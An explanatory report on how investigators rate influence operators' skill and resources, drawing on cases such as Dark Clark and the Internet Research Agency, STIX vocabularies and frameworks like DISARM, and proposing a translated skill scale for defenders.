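# Rating the skill and resources of influence operators, and using the ratings in defence

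## What a rating of an influence operator says

An influence operation is an organised, deceptive attempt to shape opinion or politics while hiding who is behind it. Investigators at AI companies, social media platforms, government agencies and research groups track such operations and rate the people who run them, mostly on their skill and on the staff, money and infrastructure they can draw on. Defenders use the ratings to decide which operations deserve attention and which safeguards to build first. Analysts of computer intrusions already rate hackers in a similar way, and STIX, a standard format for exchanging threat intelligence, has one field for skill and another for resources. Rating operators has become harder since generative AI began to supply labour and polish that once required a team.

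### Dark Clark

On 8 October 2026 OpenAI published *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*. One of its two cases is a campaign that Russian operators ran across Latin America. OpenAI named it Dark Clark, after Mia Clark, a fake persona the operators used to hire salaried researchers for a "Social Research Center", supposedly devoted to the Indian diaspora in Latin America and the region's relations with India. The employees apparently did not know they were working for Russians, according to Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, and much of what the centre published was their own good-faith research.

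Other parts of the campaign were cruder. The operators used ChatGPT to make fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings. They also posed as education officials in Lima and emailed schools with instructions to hold events about Ukraine featuring Stepan Bandera, a nationalist whom Moscow has long used to portray Ukraine as a Nazi state. Lautman (2026) reports in *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin’s Network* that, by the operators' own account, some schools complied and sent back photographs, and articles about the events then appeared in Peruvian and Polish media.

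A defender wants to know how skilled an influence operator is, what resources it has, who saw its material, and how to respond.

The evidence of the operators' skill is mixed. They used a front organisation with honest employees, which is hard to expose because the employees have nothing to hide. But they also wrote reports to their superiors in ChatGPT accounts that OpenAI could examine, which a careful team would have avoided. Paying salaries and working in several countries implies a budget, though its size is unknown. The audience was large for an influence operation. OpenAI put the campaign in Category Five of the six-category Breakout Scale, which rates how far material spreads beyond an operation's own accounts. OpenAI had never before reported disrupting an operation at that level.

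How to respond to the operation depends partly on who is behind it, which OpenAI did not firmly establish. OpenAI saw possible links to Politology, a Russian network that grew out of the late Yevgeny Prigozhin's operations and that Russia's foreign intelligence service has reportedly taken over. Part of the evidence is that the operators claimed credit for earlier Politology work, including a fabricated story about Argentina's president buying Cartier collars for his dogs. But OpenAI also found that the operators exaggerated their successes in their reports and took credit for events they had nothing to do with, so their claims are weak evidence of a link.

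### Operators, sponsors and five separate quantities

The operator is the person, team or company that runs an operation day to day. The sponsor is the government, party, company or person that pays for it or directs it. They are sometimes the same but often different, and a rating of one can be badly wrong for the other.

In a French case, Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, identified an influence operator but could not confirm who its customers were. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) traces about 70 fake news sites, with at least 8,913 articles in some 20 languages, to LKM Company, a digital advertising agency in France. The sites took different political sides in different countries, apparently depending on who was paying. Anthropic suspected one or more customers with a stake in the conflict between Rwanda and the Democratic Republic of Congo. In influence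 for hire like this, the operator's motive may be only the fee. The political intent belongs to the client, who can hire another agency if this one loses its accounts.

Benefiting from an influence operation also does not prove that a party sponsored it. One man in Gaibandha District, Bangladesh, ran an automated stream of invented news favouring the Awami League, which has been out of power since 2024. Anthropic found no proof that the party directed or funded him.

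People tend to confuse five quantities, all separate from the question of who the operator is. In each of the invented examples below, one quantity is large and the rest are small.

Sophistication is the skill an operator shows in planning and hiding an operation, choosing its targets, and producing and distributing its content. Suppose a retired journalist poses as a bus driver on a town's online forum for three years to get a parking scheme dropped. He is so convincing that the moderators ask him to join them. He would rate high on sophistication, even though he has a laptop and no budget, only forty people read his posts, and the scheme goes ahead.

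Resource level means the staff, money, infrastructure and access an operator can draw on. An operator can have many resources but little skill. For example, a ministry might pay 300 clerks to post one slogan from accounts that they all opened on the same morning and that follow only each other.

Intent is what the operator or sponsor wants to bring about, and how far they will go for it. A man who wants to wreck a national election and posts misspelt forgeries of ballot papers to eleven followers from an anonymous account has strong intent but little skill and few resources.

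Reach is the genuine audience that saw or passed on the material. Suppose two students run an anonymous page for a council candidate as a favour to a friend, and a footballer reposts one of their jokes. If four million people see it, the joke has a reach of four million, even if none of them learn which candidate it was about.

An operation's effect is the change it causes in what people believe or do. Suppose the same students, as a prank, send the sixty residents of one street a false notice that their polling station has moved. Twenty residents miss the vote as a result, in a ward where the winning margin is nine votes.

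Real operations can also take great effort and reach few people. In August 2026 OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* described the International Burke Institute, a self-styled expert community with an address in Israel, a website full of academic work and its own index of national "sovereignty". OpenAI had not previously seen a Russian operation go to such lengths, yet typical posts drew few views. The institute had also listed real experts without their agreement, including some at the Council on Foreign Relations, which published *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations*.

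An operation can also be elaborate without being skilled. The institute's articles took a good deal of labour, but the work was careless. OpenAI checked 36 of them and found that 34 were copies. One article on migration carried the name of an Australian professor of food science, and another called Germany's "traffic-light" coalition the "Svetofor coalition", using the Russian word for a traffic light.

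Investigators know least about a campaign's effect. DiResta (2026), in *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, accepts that AI can raise the quantity and quality of foreign campaigns but treats their influence on public opinion as an open question.

### What AI does for an operator

Generative AI produces text, images, audio or computer code on request, and an AI agent carries out many such steps with little supervision. Operators use both for most of the work that an office would do. They have used models to write articles, draw political cartoons, translate and remove clues to the operators' nationality. The Bangladeshi operator's program used Claude to produce batches of 15 headlines, three full stories and 15 picture prompts, and a second script queued the finished videos on YouTube. Operators also use AI for planning. Three Iranian state-aligned accounts used Claude for campaign plans,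 doctrine manuals and databases of targets, work that Anthropic thought would otherwise need a fully staffed office. Operators have found it harder to gain an audience, as Ben Nimmo of OpenAI told Michigan Public (2024). They have since automated much of their posting, but OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) still supports his point. It reports that some AI-written posts drew tens of thousands of views while others from the same batch drew almost none, and that the popularity of the posting account was probably a main reason. Uplift, meaning how much more an operator can do with AI than without it, is a separate judgement from how good the output looks.

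### Who produces ratings, and what each can see

Threat intelligence is the collection and analysis of evidence about hostile actors to help people defend against them. Several kinds of organisation apply it to influence operations, and each sees a different part of the same campaign.

An AI developer can see an operation while the operators are still building it. In the Central African Republic, Anthropic found a Russian-speaking operator using Claude to write employment contracts that demanded loyalty to Russia, along with job descriptions, a three-strike dismissal process and rubrics for scoring the staff's articles. Such documents are unusually direct evidence of how many people an operation employs and how it manages them, and they would rarely appear on a social network. But Anthropic can't see what happens once the material is published. In a Malaysian case, a Turkish firm had used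 Claude to build dashboards for about a thousand fake accounts on X, and one dashboard showed engagement figures in the millions for a senior official's account. Anthropic could not verify the figures because its only source was the firm's own software.

A developer also sees only what passes through its own models. OpenAI's *Operation “Stop News”* (2025) describes an operation, apparently run by a marketing company, that made videos with other companies' tools. In another case, an individual associated with Chinese law enforcement used ChatGPT to edit status reports on "cyber special operations". The reports described at least hundreds of staff and thousands of fake accounts, and much of the AI work ran on locally deployed models that OpenAI could not observe. If that person had edited the reports without ChatGPT, OpenAI might have seen nothing of the programme.

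A social media platform, by contrast, sees accounts, their logins and their connections to each other, and it can count who viewed, followed and shared. It usually discovers an operation only once posts are circulating, and the posts do not show who planned or paid for them. The amount of material also makes analysis difficult. In *Perspectives for Influence Operations Investigators* (edited by Smith, Bateman and Jackson, 2022), Jacob Wallis recalls a set of 3.6 million tweets from 940 accounts that Twitter had linked to the Chinese government. Three people with different specialisms had to work through it in repeated rounds of data mining and close reading.

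Government agencies may hold evidence that nobody else can lawfully obtain, such as intercepted messages and financial records. This evidence is most directly relevant to an operator's sponsor and budget. Agencies publish little of it, so outsiders can seldom check a government's rating. How much they publish also depends on politics. Axios' *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era* (2025) reported that the US government was pulling back from efforts to debunk influence campaigns and raise awareness of them.

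Security firms work from web domains, hosting records and malicious software, which they often gather while protecting clients, and from open sources. Independent researchers mostly have only public posts, websites and registration records, but they can still judge an operator's intent with some confidence when its targets form a pattern. For example, the security firm Mandiant and the Australian Strategic Policy Institute both studied a Chinese network that attacked Western rare-earth companies in 2022 and concluded that it meant to harm competitors of China's industry, according to OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026).

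A leak can reverse this order. Internal documents from GoLaxy, a Chinese technology company, showed outside researchers AI-built influence operations aimed at Taiwan and Hong Kong. The research group All Eyes on Wagner found invoices showing that Politology had paid for ChatGPT and Claude, and a tip from the group led Anthropic to the operator in the Central African Republic. For a while, the group had known more about this customer than Anthropic did.

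Investigators learn more when they combine these partial views. OpenAI's October report also covers an Iranian operation that placed nearly 100 articles in online publications under seven invented journalists' names. According to Iran Journal's *Erfundene Journalisten* (2026), one of those names, "Michael Harrison", had already surfaced in March, when Meta, Facebook's owner, stopped an Iranian campaign. Without the earlier case, the operation in the October report would look newer and less persistent than it was. A rating therefore needs to state which part of the operation the rater could see. An AI developer may rate an operator's resources as low only because the operator did most of the work elsewhere.

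### Who uses the ratings

Inside an AI company, the people who ban accounts and build detection are the first to read a rating. A ban takes little effort and may be enough for an amateur. But the Bangladeshi operator had rotated through 29 Claude accounts, and Anthropic expected him to try again, so it built detectors around the way he worked. Platforms also have to decide where to put investigators' time. Governments decide whether to warn the public, brief a target, or impose sanctions on a sponsor. Election officials and editors have to judge whether publicity would help the operation more than its own efforts could.

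Mistakes do harm in each case. Smith and her co-editors' collection warns that overblown findings waste resources and produce bad policy, that a wrong attribution could lead a state to retaliate on false grounds, and that investigators who mistake ordinary users for part of an operation may get them censored. Underrating is also harmful, because a defender who dismisses a patient, well-funded operator as a nuisance will face that operator again with a larger network. Analysts have also lacked shared standards for these judgements. A third of respondents named this as an important concern in a 2020 survey of the field by the Partnership for Countering Influence Operations, a project at the Carnegie Endowment.

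## Choosing scales for skill and for resources

To rate an influence operator, an investigator needs defined levels. Analysts of computer intrusions already have them. *STIX Version 2.1 Errata 01* (2025), from OASIS, the standards body that maintains STIX, lists seven levels of skill, which it calls sophistication, and six levels of resources. The table gives both lists in full, in plain words.

| List | Level | Plain meaning |
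|---|---|---|
| Sophistication | none | Has ordinary computer skills, runs tools without understanding them and cannot attack a chosen target |
| Sophistication | minimal | Uses well-known scripts by other people against known weaknesses, and cannot research a target |
| Sophistication | intermediate | Has the skills of an IT professional, handles existing attack toolkits well, plans the attack and takes some care to stay hidden |
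| Sophistication | advanced | Writes new tools to exploit weaknesses that are already public |
| Sophistication | expert | Exploits weaknesses that nobody has reported and builds tools from scratch |
| Sophistication | innovator | Belongs to a well-funded professional team that discovers weaknesses and invents new kinds of attack |
| Sophistication | strategic | Acts for a state that can plant weaknesses in commercial products during design, manufacture or delivery |
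| Resource level | individual | Acts alone, with an average person's means |
| Resource level | club | Volunteers who stay in touch for years, often with little interest in the particular target |
| Resource level | contest | A short-lived, perhaps anonymous group that breaks up once it has reached a single goal |
| Resource level | team | A lasting, formal group with a leader, usually in one region |
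| Resource level | organization | Larger and richer than a team, usually a company or crime syndicate working in several regions |
| Resource level | government | Controls public assets, has very large resources and lasts |

Both fields are optional, and each takes one value. OASIS separates them because skill and resources do not always go together. A brilliant attacker may have almost no resources, while someone who can barely run other people's scripts may have the means of an organised crime ring. The same is true of influence operators, as with the retired journalist with his laptop and the ministry with its 300 clerks.

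### The resource levels and Intel's library

The resource levels are older than STIX. *Attack Resource Level*, a page from version 2.0 of the standard, credits them to the Threat Agent Library, which the chip maker Intel published in 2007. Casey (2007), in *Threat Agent Library Helps Identify Information Security Risks*, explains that Intel wanted the library because its risk managers had no agreed vocabulary for attackers. People understood even a word like "spy" very differently. A disproportionate share of the money for protection also went to defending against the attackers who got the most publicity. Nearly two dozen specialists therefore spent hundreds of hours defining 22 typical threats, from the untrained employee to the government spy. Each was a unique combination of eight attributes, including skill and resources.

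Casey tied each resource level to a minimum skill. His library had only four skill levels: none, minimal, operational and adept. An individual could have no skill, a club needed at least minimal skill, a contest or team had to be at least operational, and an organization or government had to be adept. This is reasonable for planning a company's defences, since a large group can usually find somebody competent.

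The link between resources and skill caused trouble when Casey helped to adapt the levels for STIX. In *Threat Actor items*, a July 2016 message to an OASIS mailing list, he reworded the definition of the "contest" resource level and put three question marks in place of its minimum skill. The published list has no minimums, but OASIS kept a general statement that a resource level implies access to at least a certain level of skill. That is hard to reconcile with its reason for separating the two. Raters of influence operators should ignore the statement, since the ministry could afford good propagandists but hired clerks.

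Apart from that, the resource levels suit influence work fairly well, because they describe kinds of groups and require no hacking. The man in Bangladesh with the automated news stream counts as an individual. A club might be a group of volunteers who have spread rumours about the same politician for years. A contest might be a few hundred forum users who agree to push a false story into the trending topics for one evening. LKM Company, the French agency with the 70 fake news sites, counts as an organization.

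The levels are coarse. An agency with four staff and clients in two countries would count as an organization, and so would a contractor with 600 staff. The order of the middle levels is also doubtful, because the levels mix size with formality and duration, and a contest can involve far more people than a team. Casey did not intend the library for investigating actual events, and an investigator who uses the levels that way should record any known headcount and budget beside the level.

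STIX also has a list of roles, including sponsor, director and agent, which helps analysts describe influence for hire. If a ministry pays a marketing agency to run fake accounts, an analyst can enter the ministry as a sponsor with government-level resources and the agency as an agent with organization-level resources. A single entry for both would overstate the agency's resources.

### Why the skill levels do not fit

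The STIX skill levels would give absurd results if a rater applied them literally to influence operators, because almost all the levels depend on what a person can do to a computer system. Experts install rootkits, which hide an intruder inside a machine. Innovators find software flaws that nobody else knows about, and strategic actors tamper with products before customers buy them. A gifted programmer who wrote unreadable propaganda could therefore rate as an expert. The operators of Dark Clark hid behind honest, paid researchers and impersonated education officials, but neither tactic would raise their rating above "none".

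Some influence operators break into computers, for example to steal emails and leak them. The original levels fit the theft, so a rater can use them for just that part of the operation.

Intel's version was broader. Casey's example of an adept, his highest level, is an opponent in a lawsuit, who would be expert in legal methods and might never hack anything. By the time of STIX's *ThreatActorSophisticationVocab-1.0*, which preceded the current list, the test was hacking skill. Its five levels were aspirant, novice, practitioner, expert and innovator. An expert on that list could modify existing programs but could not write sophisticated ones from scratch, while an expert on the current list can build tools from scratch. Old and new records may therefore use the same word for people of different ability, so a rating needs to name the version of the scale used.

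The top two skill levels in STIX also reflect resources. An innovator typically has good funding and works in a team, and a strategic actor is a state. A lone inventor of new methods has no obvious place on the scale, although OASIS uses the example of such a person to explain why it separates skill from resources.

Researchers have adapted STIX to disinformation without using a skill rating. Sánchez González, Pastor-Galindo and Ruipérez-Valiente (2025) converted more than 100 incidents into the format in *Toward interoperable representation and sharing of disinformation incidents in cyber threat intelligence*. Their worked example is a 2022 campaign alleging that Ukraine had sold French howitzers on the black market. The simplified entry for the actor gives the name "Russia" and the type "nation-state", but includes nothing about skill or resources.

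Analysts can adapt both lists because OASIS made them open vocabularies. They should normally use the listed terms but may substitute their own. A team that shares ratings should give any redefined level a distinct name, such as "influence-advanced", because a recipient who reads "advanced" will expect somebody who writes attack software.

### A translated skill scale for influence operations

The translation below is this report's own. OASIS has not adopted it, and nobody has tested whether independent raters would agree when using it. It keeps the seven words, their order and most of what separates one STIX level from the next, such as whether people plan their own campaigns, build their own tools or find new weaknesses.

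Translating the scale to influence operations changes the meaning of "weakness" and "tool". A weakness is a gap in a platform's detection, an editor's checks or an audience's caution. The tools are accounts, personas, websites and posting software. The closest equivalent to a supply chain is the sources from which other people get their information, such as news agencies, pollsters and reference works. The translated scale leaves out money, team size and state backing because the resource level already covers them.

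| Level | What the operator can do | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| none | Posts material without choosing an audience or disguising where it comes from | A shopkeeper buys 5,000 followers and urges them, in a language few of them read, to vote for his cousin |
| minimal | Copies familiar methods, with no study of the audience and little disguise | The ministry's 300 clerks post their one slogan |
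| intermediate | Uses familiar methods competently, chooses an audience and stops the accounts from giving each other away | A party worker runs 20 bought accounts as parents in one school district, each with its own habits and opinions |
| advanced | Builds original personas, outlets or software to get round known defences, and rebuilds them after a takedown | An agency runs a false local news site with a believable archive, and has another site ready when a platform blocks the first |
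| expert | Finds new openings through research and stays hidden from a determined investigation | An operator notices that a regional newspaper stops checking letters over the holidays, and gets a forged one from a hospital director printed |
| innovator | Invents kinds of operation that defenders have not met before | An operator founds a fan club for a television series and persuades 2,000 sincere fans to lobby for a trade bill as part of the plot |
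| strategic | Controls a source that others rely on, so that honest people pass on its material in their ordinary work | An operator secretly owns the service that supplies local newspapers with election results, and reports them accurately for six years before changing one |

An operator moves from minimal to intermediate by choosing an audience and planning for it. *The Diamond Model for Influence Operations Analysis*, from the threat intelligence company Recorded Future, gives some support for weighting this step heavily. In its account, sophisticated operators put extensive resources into studying an audience and may practise on it for weeks or months to learn which topics work and what defences they will meet. This is a practitioners' observation unsupported by measurements, but it matches how STIX treats research into a target.

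Operators rate as advanced rather than intermediate in skill if they build their own tools and networks instead of buying them. An operator who rents a ready-made network of 10,000 accounts and manages it well is still intermediate, because the network's size counts towards the rating for resources.

The line between advanced and expert is harder to draw, because it depends on whether a weakness was already known. Software defenders publish registers of known flaws that an analyst can check, but nobody keeps one for the weaknesses influence operators exploit, such as inattentive newspapers. Raters therefore have to judge novelty from the cases they have seen, and an inexperienced rater may class too many operators as expert. The best available check is a second, more experienced rater.

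Only an operator who controls a trusted source should rate as strategic. The International Burke Institute merely tried to look like a trusted source, which is evidence of its intent. A strategic operator need not be a state. If every newspaper in a country took its casualty figures from one statistician's free spreadsheet, that statistician could reach the top skill level by falsifying them, with only an individual's resources.

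The table describes what can be observed in an operation. If an AI model built the operator's news site, raters need to correct the level for that uplift before they can infer much about the people involved.

### Frameworks that describe operations

Investigators also have frameworks for describing operations consistently. These help a rater collect evidence, but four of the best known (ABCDE, SCOTCH, the adapted Diamond Model and DISARM) contain no grades for the operator.

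James Pamment, a researcher at Lund University, set out the ABCDE framework for EU institutions in *The EU's Role in Fighting Disinformation* (2020). The letters stand for actors, behaviour, content, degree and effect. *ABCDE Framework*, a guide on the website Debunk.org, turns them into questions. Under degree, for example, the investigator records how the content spread and which audiences it targeted and reached. The actor heading is the closest to a rating. It covers the actor's reach, capacity and intent, according to *What is the ABCDE Framework?* (Julian, 2025). But ABCDE has no levels of capacity, so an investigator who finds a staff of 30 must judge without guidance whether that is a lot.

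The Atlantic Council's *SCOTCH* (2021) is for quick briefings. It describes an operation under six headings: source, channel, objective, target, composition and hook. Composition means the words and images in the material, and the hook is the technical trick and the psychological weakness that the operator exploits. An analyst can cover all six in one sentence. In the Atlantic Council's example, non-state actors use Facebook, Twitter and low-quality outlets to undermine the 2020 US election among conservatives, with fake images and hijacked hashtags. A decision-maker can act on that sentence, but it doesn't show how skilled the operator is.

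SCOTCH does contain a hint about skill, since the Atlantic Council listed deepfakes and machine-written text among the features that more sophisticated operations may have. Both have since become cheap and easy to make, so a rater who still relied on them would overrate many amateurs.

The Diamond Model comes from intrusion analysis, where its four corners are the adversary, the victim, the adversary's capabilities and the infrastructure. Recorded Future renamed the first two "influencer" and "audience" and put narrative in the middle, because it considers a story the core of every influence operation. The model shows connections well, such as those between an audience's grievances and the story an operator tells it. The "capabilities" corner could mislead a rater, though, because it only lists the operator's methods, and the analyst must still judge how well the operator used them.

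DISARM is the most detailed of the four. It divides operations into four phases: plan, prepare, execute and assess. In *Influence Operations in Social Networks*, Pastor-Galindo, Nespoli and colleagues (2025) count 16 tactics within these phases and more than 100 techniques under the tactics. Several European bodies use DISARM, including the EU's diplomatic service. In the howitzer case, Sánchez González and colleagues recorded techniques such as using fake experts, cross-posting and attracting traditional media. They found nothing to record under the assess phase, which covers how operators review their own results. Outsiders rarely see these reviews, although an AI developer might if the operators use its model to write their progress reports.

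A DISARM label shows that an operator did something but not how well. The label for creating fake research would apply equally to an original study that took a year and to the Burke Institute's copied articles. Sánchez González and colleagues, who chose DISARM for their project, also note that DISARM does not explicitly analyse actors. The Carnegie Endowment's *The Online Operations Kill Chain* (2023), another model for describing and comparing operations, also describes what operators do.

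Counting the DISARM techniques or strategies an operator uses gives only a rough measure of skill. Pastor-Galindo and colleagues grouped DISARM's social media techniques into seven strategies, such as releasing a narrative, amplifying it or harassing opponents, and examined 80 campaigns aimed at elections and referendums between 2014 and 2024. In 74 of them the operators combined two or more strategies, most often four, and the researchers describe those who combined five as more sophisticated. Coordinating many strategies does take some ability, but the count also rises with the number of staff and with the time investigators spent looking. It also ignores how well each strategy was carried out, so an operator who uses many strategies badly will score higher than one who uses a single strategy so well that few people notice it.

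### Published scales for operators

No published scale for grading the capability of influence operators is in common use, though several published works address part of the problem. Sánchez González and colleagues compared five frameworks and found that only BEND, from Carnegie Mellon University and the US Army, included quantitative analysis. They describe BEND as a way to evaluate a campaign's impact and scale. Brookings' *The Breakout Scale* also concerns impact. The NATO StratCom COE, a research centre on strategic communications, proposed a framework for assessing the capability of countries that defend themselves against influence operations, rather than that of the operators.

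The closest match is a three-point scale in the Oxford Internet Institute's *2020 Global Inventory of Organized Social Media Manipulation* (2021). It rates the capacity of each country's "cyber troops" (people who manipulate opinion online for governments and parties) as high, medium or low. The grade combines the number of government actors, the sophistication of their tools, the number of campaigns, the size and permanence of the teams, and their spending. The institute calls the measure simplistic. It is also several years old, and a country's grade is little help in rating one contractor there.

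Ratings can be inconsistent when one grade covers so much. The institute defines medium-capacity teams as employing full-time staff all year round, but its table marks 18 of the 37 medium-capacity countries as having only temporary teams. Serbia's teams are permanent and centralised, yet they are rated low, a grade for small teams that may work only around elections. The institute puts Australia in the high group in its text but in the medium group in its table. It may have had good reasons for individual grades, since it weighed other things as well, but a reader can't work out those reasons from the grade alone.

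A detailed assessment of one operator avoids this problem. In *Beyond Operation Doppelgänger*, Pamment and Tsurtsumia (2025) assessed the capabilities of the Social Design Agency, a Russian organisation that helped run a campaign of fake news sites imitating established media. They had more than 3,000 leaked documents on the agency's methods, funding, objectives and internal communication. Few investigators will have that much evidence, and a team comparing 50 operators needs a shorter form of assessment.

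### One score or several

Skill and resources need separate ratings at the least, because operators with the same combined score may call for different responses. A skilled operator with little money may find a way round a new detection method, while a well-funded but unskilled one may simply buy more accounts and repeat the same mistakes. A single score is convenient, since a team with 40 open cases can sort them in a minute and a minister will remember the result, but it hides this difference.

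There is also a case for rating parts of skill separately, because operators are better at some tasks than others. On the translated scale, Dark Clark's use of honest employees as cover looks expert, while writing reports to superiors in ChatGPT looks minimal. An average would describe neither. A rater could score planning, hiding, targeting, production and distribution separately, but each score needs its own evidence, and much of it will be missing. A workable compromise is to give one overall skill level and add a sentence about whatever differs most from it.

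### Words or numbers

Numbers sort easily and make changes over time visible, but they shouldn't be used for arithmetic here. The levels have an order, and nobody has measured the distances between them. If none is 1 and strategic is 7, an expert, at 5, doesn't necessarily have five times the skill of the shopkeeper with the bought followers. For the same reason, operators shouldn't be ranked by multiplying skill by resources. OASIS gives no numbers for the sophistication levels, though it does for a scale with a different purpose. Analysts can rate their agreement with somebody else's STIX entry in five steps from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", which they may treat as 1 to 5 so that others can compile the answers.

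Words can mislead too, because people already have ideas about what they mean. Intel met this problem in 2007, so Casey advised risk managers to identify an attacker's attributes first and look at the names afterwards. The same advice applies to influence operators. A rater who starts by asking whether an operator is "advanced" will probably find some reason to say yes. It's safer to write down what the operator did, compare it with the definitions and only then choose the word. The team can still keep a number in its database for sorting, as long as nobody adds the numbers up.

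### The operator or the single campaign

In STIX, sophistication describes only a threat actor, meaning the people, while resource level can also describe an intrusion set, a group of related activities and resources. SCOTCH works for a single operation or a whole campaign. Recorded Future says analysts can use its Diamond Model to collect everything they know about an operator, but recommends concentrating on one campaign in practice.

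The evidence for rating a single campaign has clear limits and dates. An error in attribution does less damage, because the rating doesn't depend on who ran other campaigns. But skilled people sometimes do simple work. An operator who floods a hashtag with crude slogans may have decided they were enough. OASIS defines sophistication as the skill an actor must have to perform the attack, so one campaign can establish only a minimum for the operator's skill.

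A rating of the operator is more useful for predicting what comes next, and it can draw on several campaigns. But any mistake in linking those campaigns carries over into the rating. If an investigator wrongly credited the Dark Clark operators with all of Politology's earlier work, the operators would look more experienced than they are. A campaign can also have several operators. The Social Design Agency was only one of the organisations behind Doppelgänger, so a rating of the campaign would not necessarily describe the agency.

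It makes sense to rate each campaign first, and then to give the operator the highest level shown in any campaign that the evidence firmly links to it. The rating can include the date of that campaign, because skilled staff leave and contractors change.

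## Estimating staff, money and infrastructure

To give an operator a resource level, an investigator has to estimate its staff numbers, its spending, and the accounts, servers and official powers it can use. Operators hide this information, and few people outside the police see their payroll records, so investigators rely on court papers, leaks, AI chat logs, sales proposals, advertising bills and published material. These sources can lead to very different estimates of the same operator's size.

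### Ranking the evidence

The table ranks six kinds of evidence by how well they support an estimate of an operator's total resources. Evidence ranks higher if it records staff or money directly, and if its author had little reason to exaggerate.

| Rank | Evidence | Main strength | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Court filings and seized records | Officials can obtain bank and company records, and they swear to what they write | Prosecutors choose what helps to prove a crime, and the figures may cover far more than one operation |
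| 2 | Leaked internal documents | They can include budgets, staff lists and private messages | Files may be missing, forged or unsigned, and they mix plans and sales talk with records |
| 3 | Work reports that operators paste into AI tools | The AI developer sees the text, the account and the date at first hand | The writer may want to please a superior, and the developer sees only what that person pastes |
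| 4 | Price lists and proposals | They show what an operator offers and hopes to charge | The operator may never have sold the service, or had the staff to provide it |
| 5 | Advertising spend | Platforms know the exact sums | Advertising may be a tiny part of the budget, and a middleman may have paid |
| 6 | Inference from output | Anyone can attempt it | Software, hired firms and rented accounts can make three people look like 300 |

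Leaks usually rank above work reports because they give an investigator more to compare. Someone with 3,000 files can check a boast in one against an invoice in another. But an AI developer at least knows that a real customer entered the report, whereas a leaker may have altered or invented files, so an unauthenticated leak belongs near the bottom of the table.

Proposals are better evidence of an operation's total cost than advertising bills. The bills are more accurate, but a proposal may cover staff, travel and everything else the operator would need. The proposed price is still weak evidence of actual spending. For example, the Russian media network Rybar used ChatGPT to work on proposals that included a campaign costing up to $600,000 a year, but OpenAI could find no activity on the ground that matched them.

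### The Internet Research Agency

US prosecutors have published unusually detailed figures on the staff and budget of Project Lakhta, the Russian programme that included the Internet Research Agency, a "troll farm" in St Petersburg that interfered in the 2016 US election. In February 2018 a grand jury indicted 13 Russians and three companies, including the agency and its funder, Yevgeny Prigozhin. The US Department of Justice's *Grand Jury Indicts Thirteen Russian Individuals and Three Russian Companies* put the agency's staff in the hundreds and its annual budget in the millions of dollars. CyberScoop's *Indictments reveal how Russia's 2016 election information warfare worked* reported that the indictment gave a monthly budget of more than $1.25 million for the whole project. Axios' *Lessons about Russian social media meddling from Mueller's indictment* (2018) reported that more than 80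 people worked in the "translator project", the part of the agency that targeted Americans.

Later that year, in *Criminal Complaint*, FBI agent Holt (2018) accused Elena Khusyaynova, the project's chief accountant, of conspiracy. He itemised the project's spending using the budgets she sent about once a month to Concord, Prigozhin's company. She recorded actual spending of 720 million rubles in 2016 (about $12 million at Holt's rate of 60 rubles to the dollar) and 733 million rubles in 2017. The items ranged from proxy servers and Facebook advertisements to office rent and rubbish collection.

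The $12 million paid for the 80 people in the translator project, hundreds of other employees across at least a dozen companies, and operations aimed at Russians, Ukrainians and people in the EU. Only some of the project's work concerned the United States. An investigator who divided the full sum by 80 would get $150,000 a head, and might wrongly picture a small team of very expensive specialists.

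Planned budgets can also differ from what the operator received. Holt's largest total, more than $35 million between January 2016 and June 2018, comes from proposed budgets. For April 2018 Khusyaynova proposed more than 107 million rubles, but the two requests for money that Holt lists for that month add up to 53 million. The difference doesn't prove a shortfall, because there may have been other requests, but it is a reason for investigators to record whether a figure was proposed, requested or spent.

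Khusyaynova's accounts show that advertising spending reveals little about an operation's total budget. From January to June 2018, she recorded just over $60,000 for advertisements on Facebook and about $6,000 for Instagram. The project's proposed budget for those six months was more than $10 million, so even a complete record of advertising sales would have shown Facebook, which owned both platforms, less than 1% of the money.

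Tracing the payments from outside would not have helped much either. Concord labelled them as software support and development and sent them through about 14 bank accounts, so an investigator without Khusyaynova's records would have found what looked like a software business.

Both filings are accusations, and Holt included only the facts he thought necessary to establish probable cause. Even so, a permanent staff of hundreds, with departments for graphics, data analysis, search rankings, IT and finance, clearly puts the agency at the "organization" level. Its numbers are a poor basis for judging newer operators, because they come from a time when people had to write the posts.

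### The Social Design Agency

The Social Design Agency ran much of Doppelgänger, the campaign of cloned news sites that began in 2022. Journalists have obtained two sets of its internal files. *Leaked Files from Putin's Troll Factory* (Laine and Morozova, 2024) is based on the first set, which contains thousands of documents from the agency's servers. The agency's records listed "ideologists", eight "commentators" and a "bot farm operator". In a report on the first four months of 2024, the agency claimed that its bots had generated 33.9 million comments. By its own count, it also produced almost 40,000 items for social media, including 4,641 videos and about 2,500 memes or graphics.

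The comments come to about 280,000 a day. If the eight commentators had typed them all, each would have written 35,000 a day, or more than one a second for an eight-hour shift. Software must therefore have produced nearly all of them, unless the agency inflated the count or had helpers who weren't on the list. An investigator who had only the comments and assumed that a paid commenter writes 100 a day would have estimated a staff of 2,800.

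Eight staff is too low an estimate for the agency as a whole. *Leaked Russian Docs Reveal 'Cognitive Strikes' on the West* (Laine, Vunš and Lozovsky, 2026) reports that in May 2026 the United Kingdom announced sanctions against 49 people who worked there, including writers, translators and video makers. A government can only sanction people it has identified, so 49 is a minimum.

The Russian presidential administration was the agency's main funder for this work, and the agency had strong reasons to report good news. Khodorkovsky blog's *Projects 2026*, a translation of one leaked file published by opponents of the Kremlin, describes the agency as reporting to the administration's first deputy chief of staff, Sergei Kiriyenko, with some reports possibly reaching Vladimir Putin.

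Some of the agency's measures of success were outside its control. It would count one project as successful if the far-right Alternative for Germany polled at 20%, and it set the same target for France's National Rally. In a document written after the 2024 European elections, the agency called the larger number of right-wing members "a serious success of the campaign in social networks". A party can rise in the polls because of high rents or a rival's scandal, and a contractor that takes credit for the rise will look more capable than it is. The agency cautioned in the same document that far-right politicians do not always help Russia once they have won.

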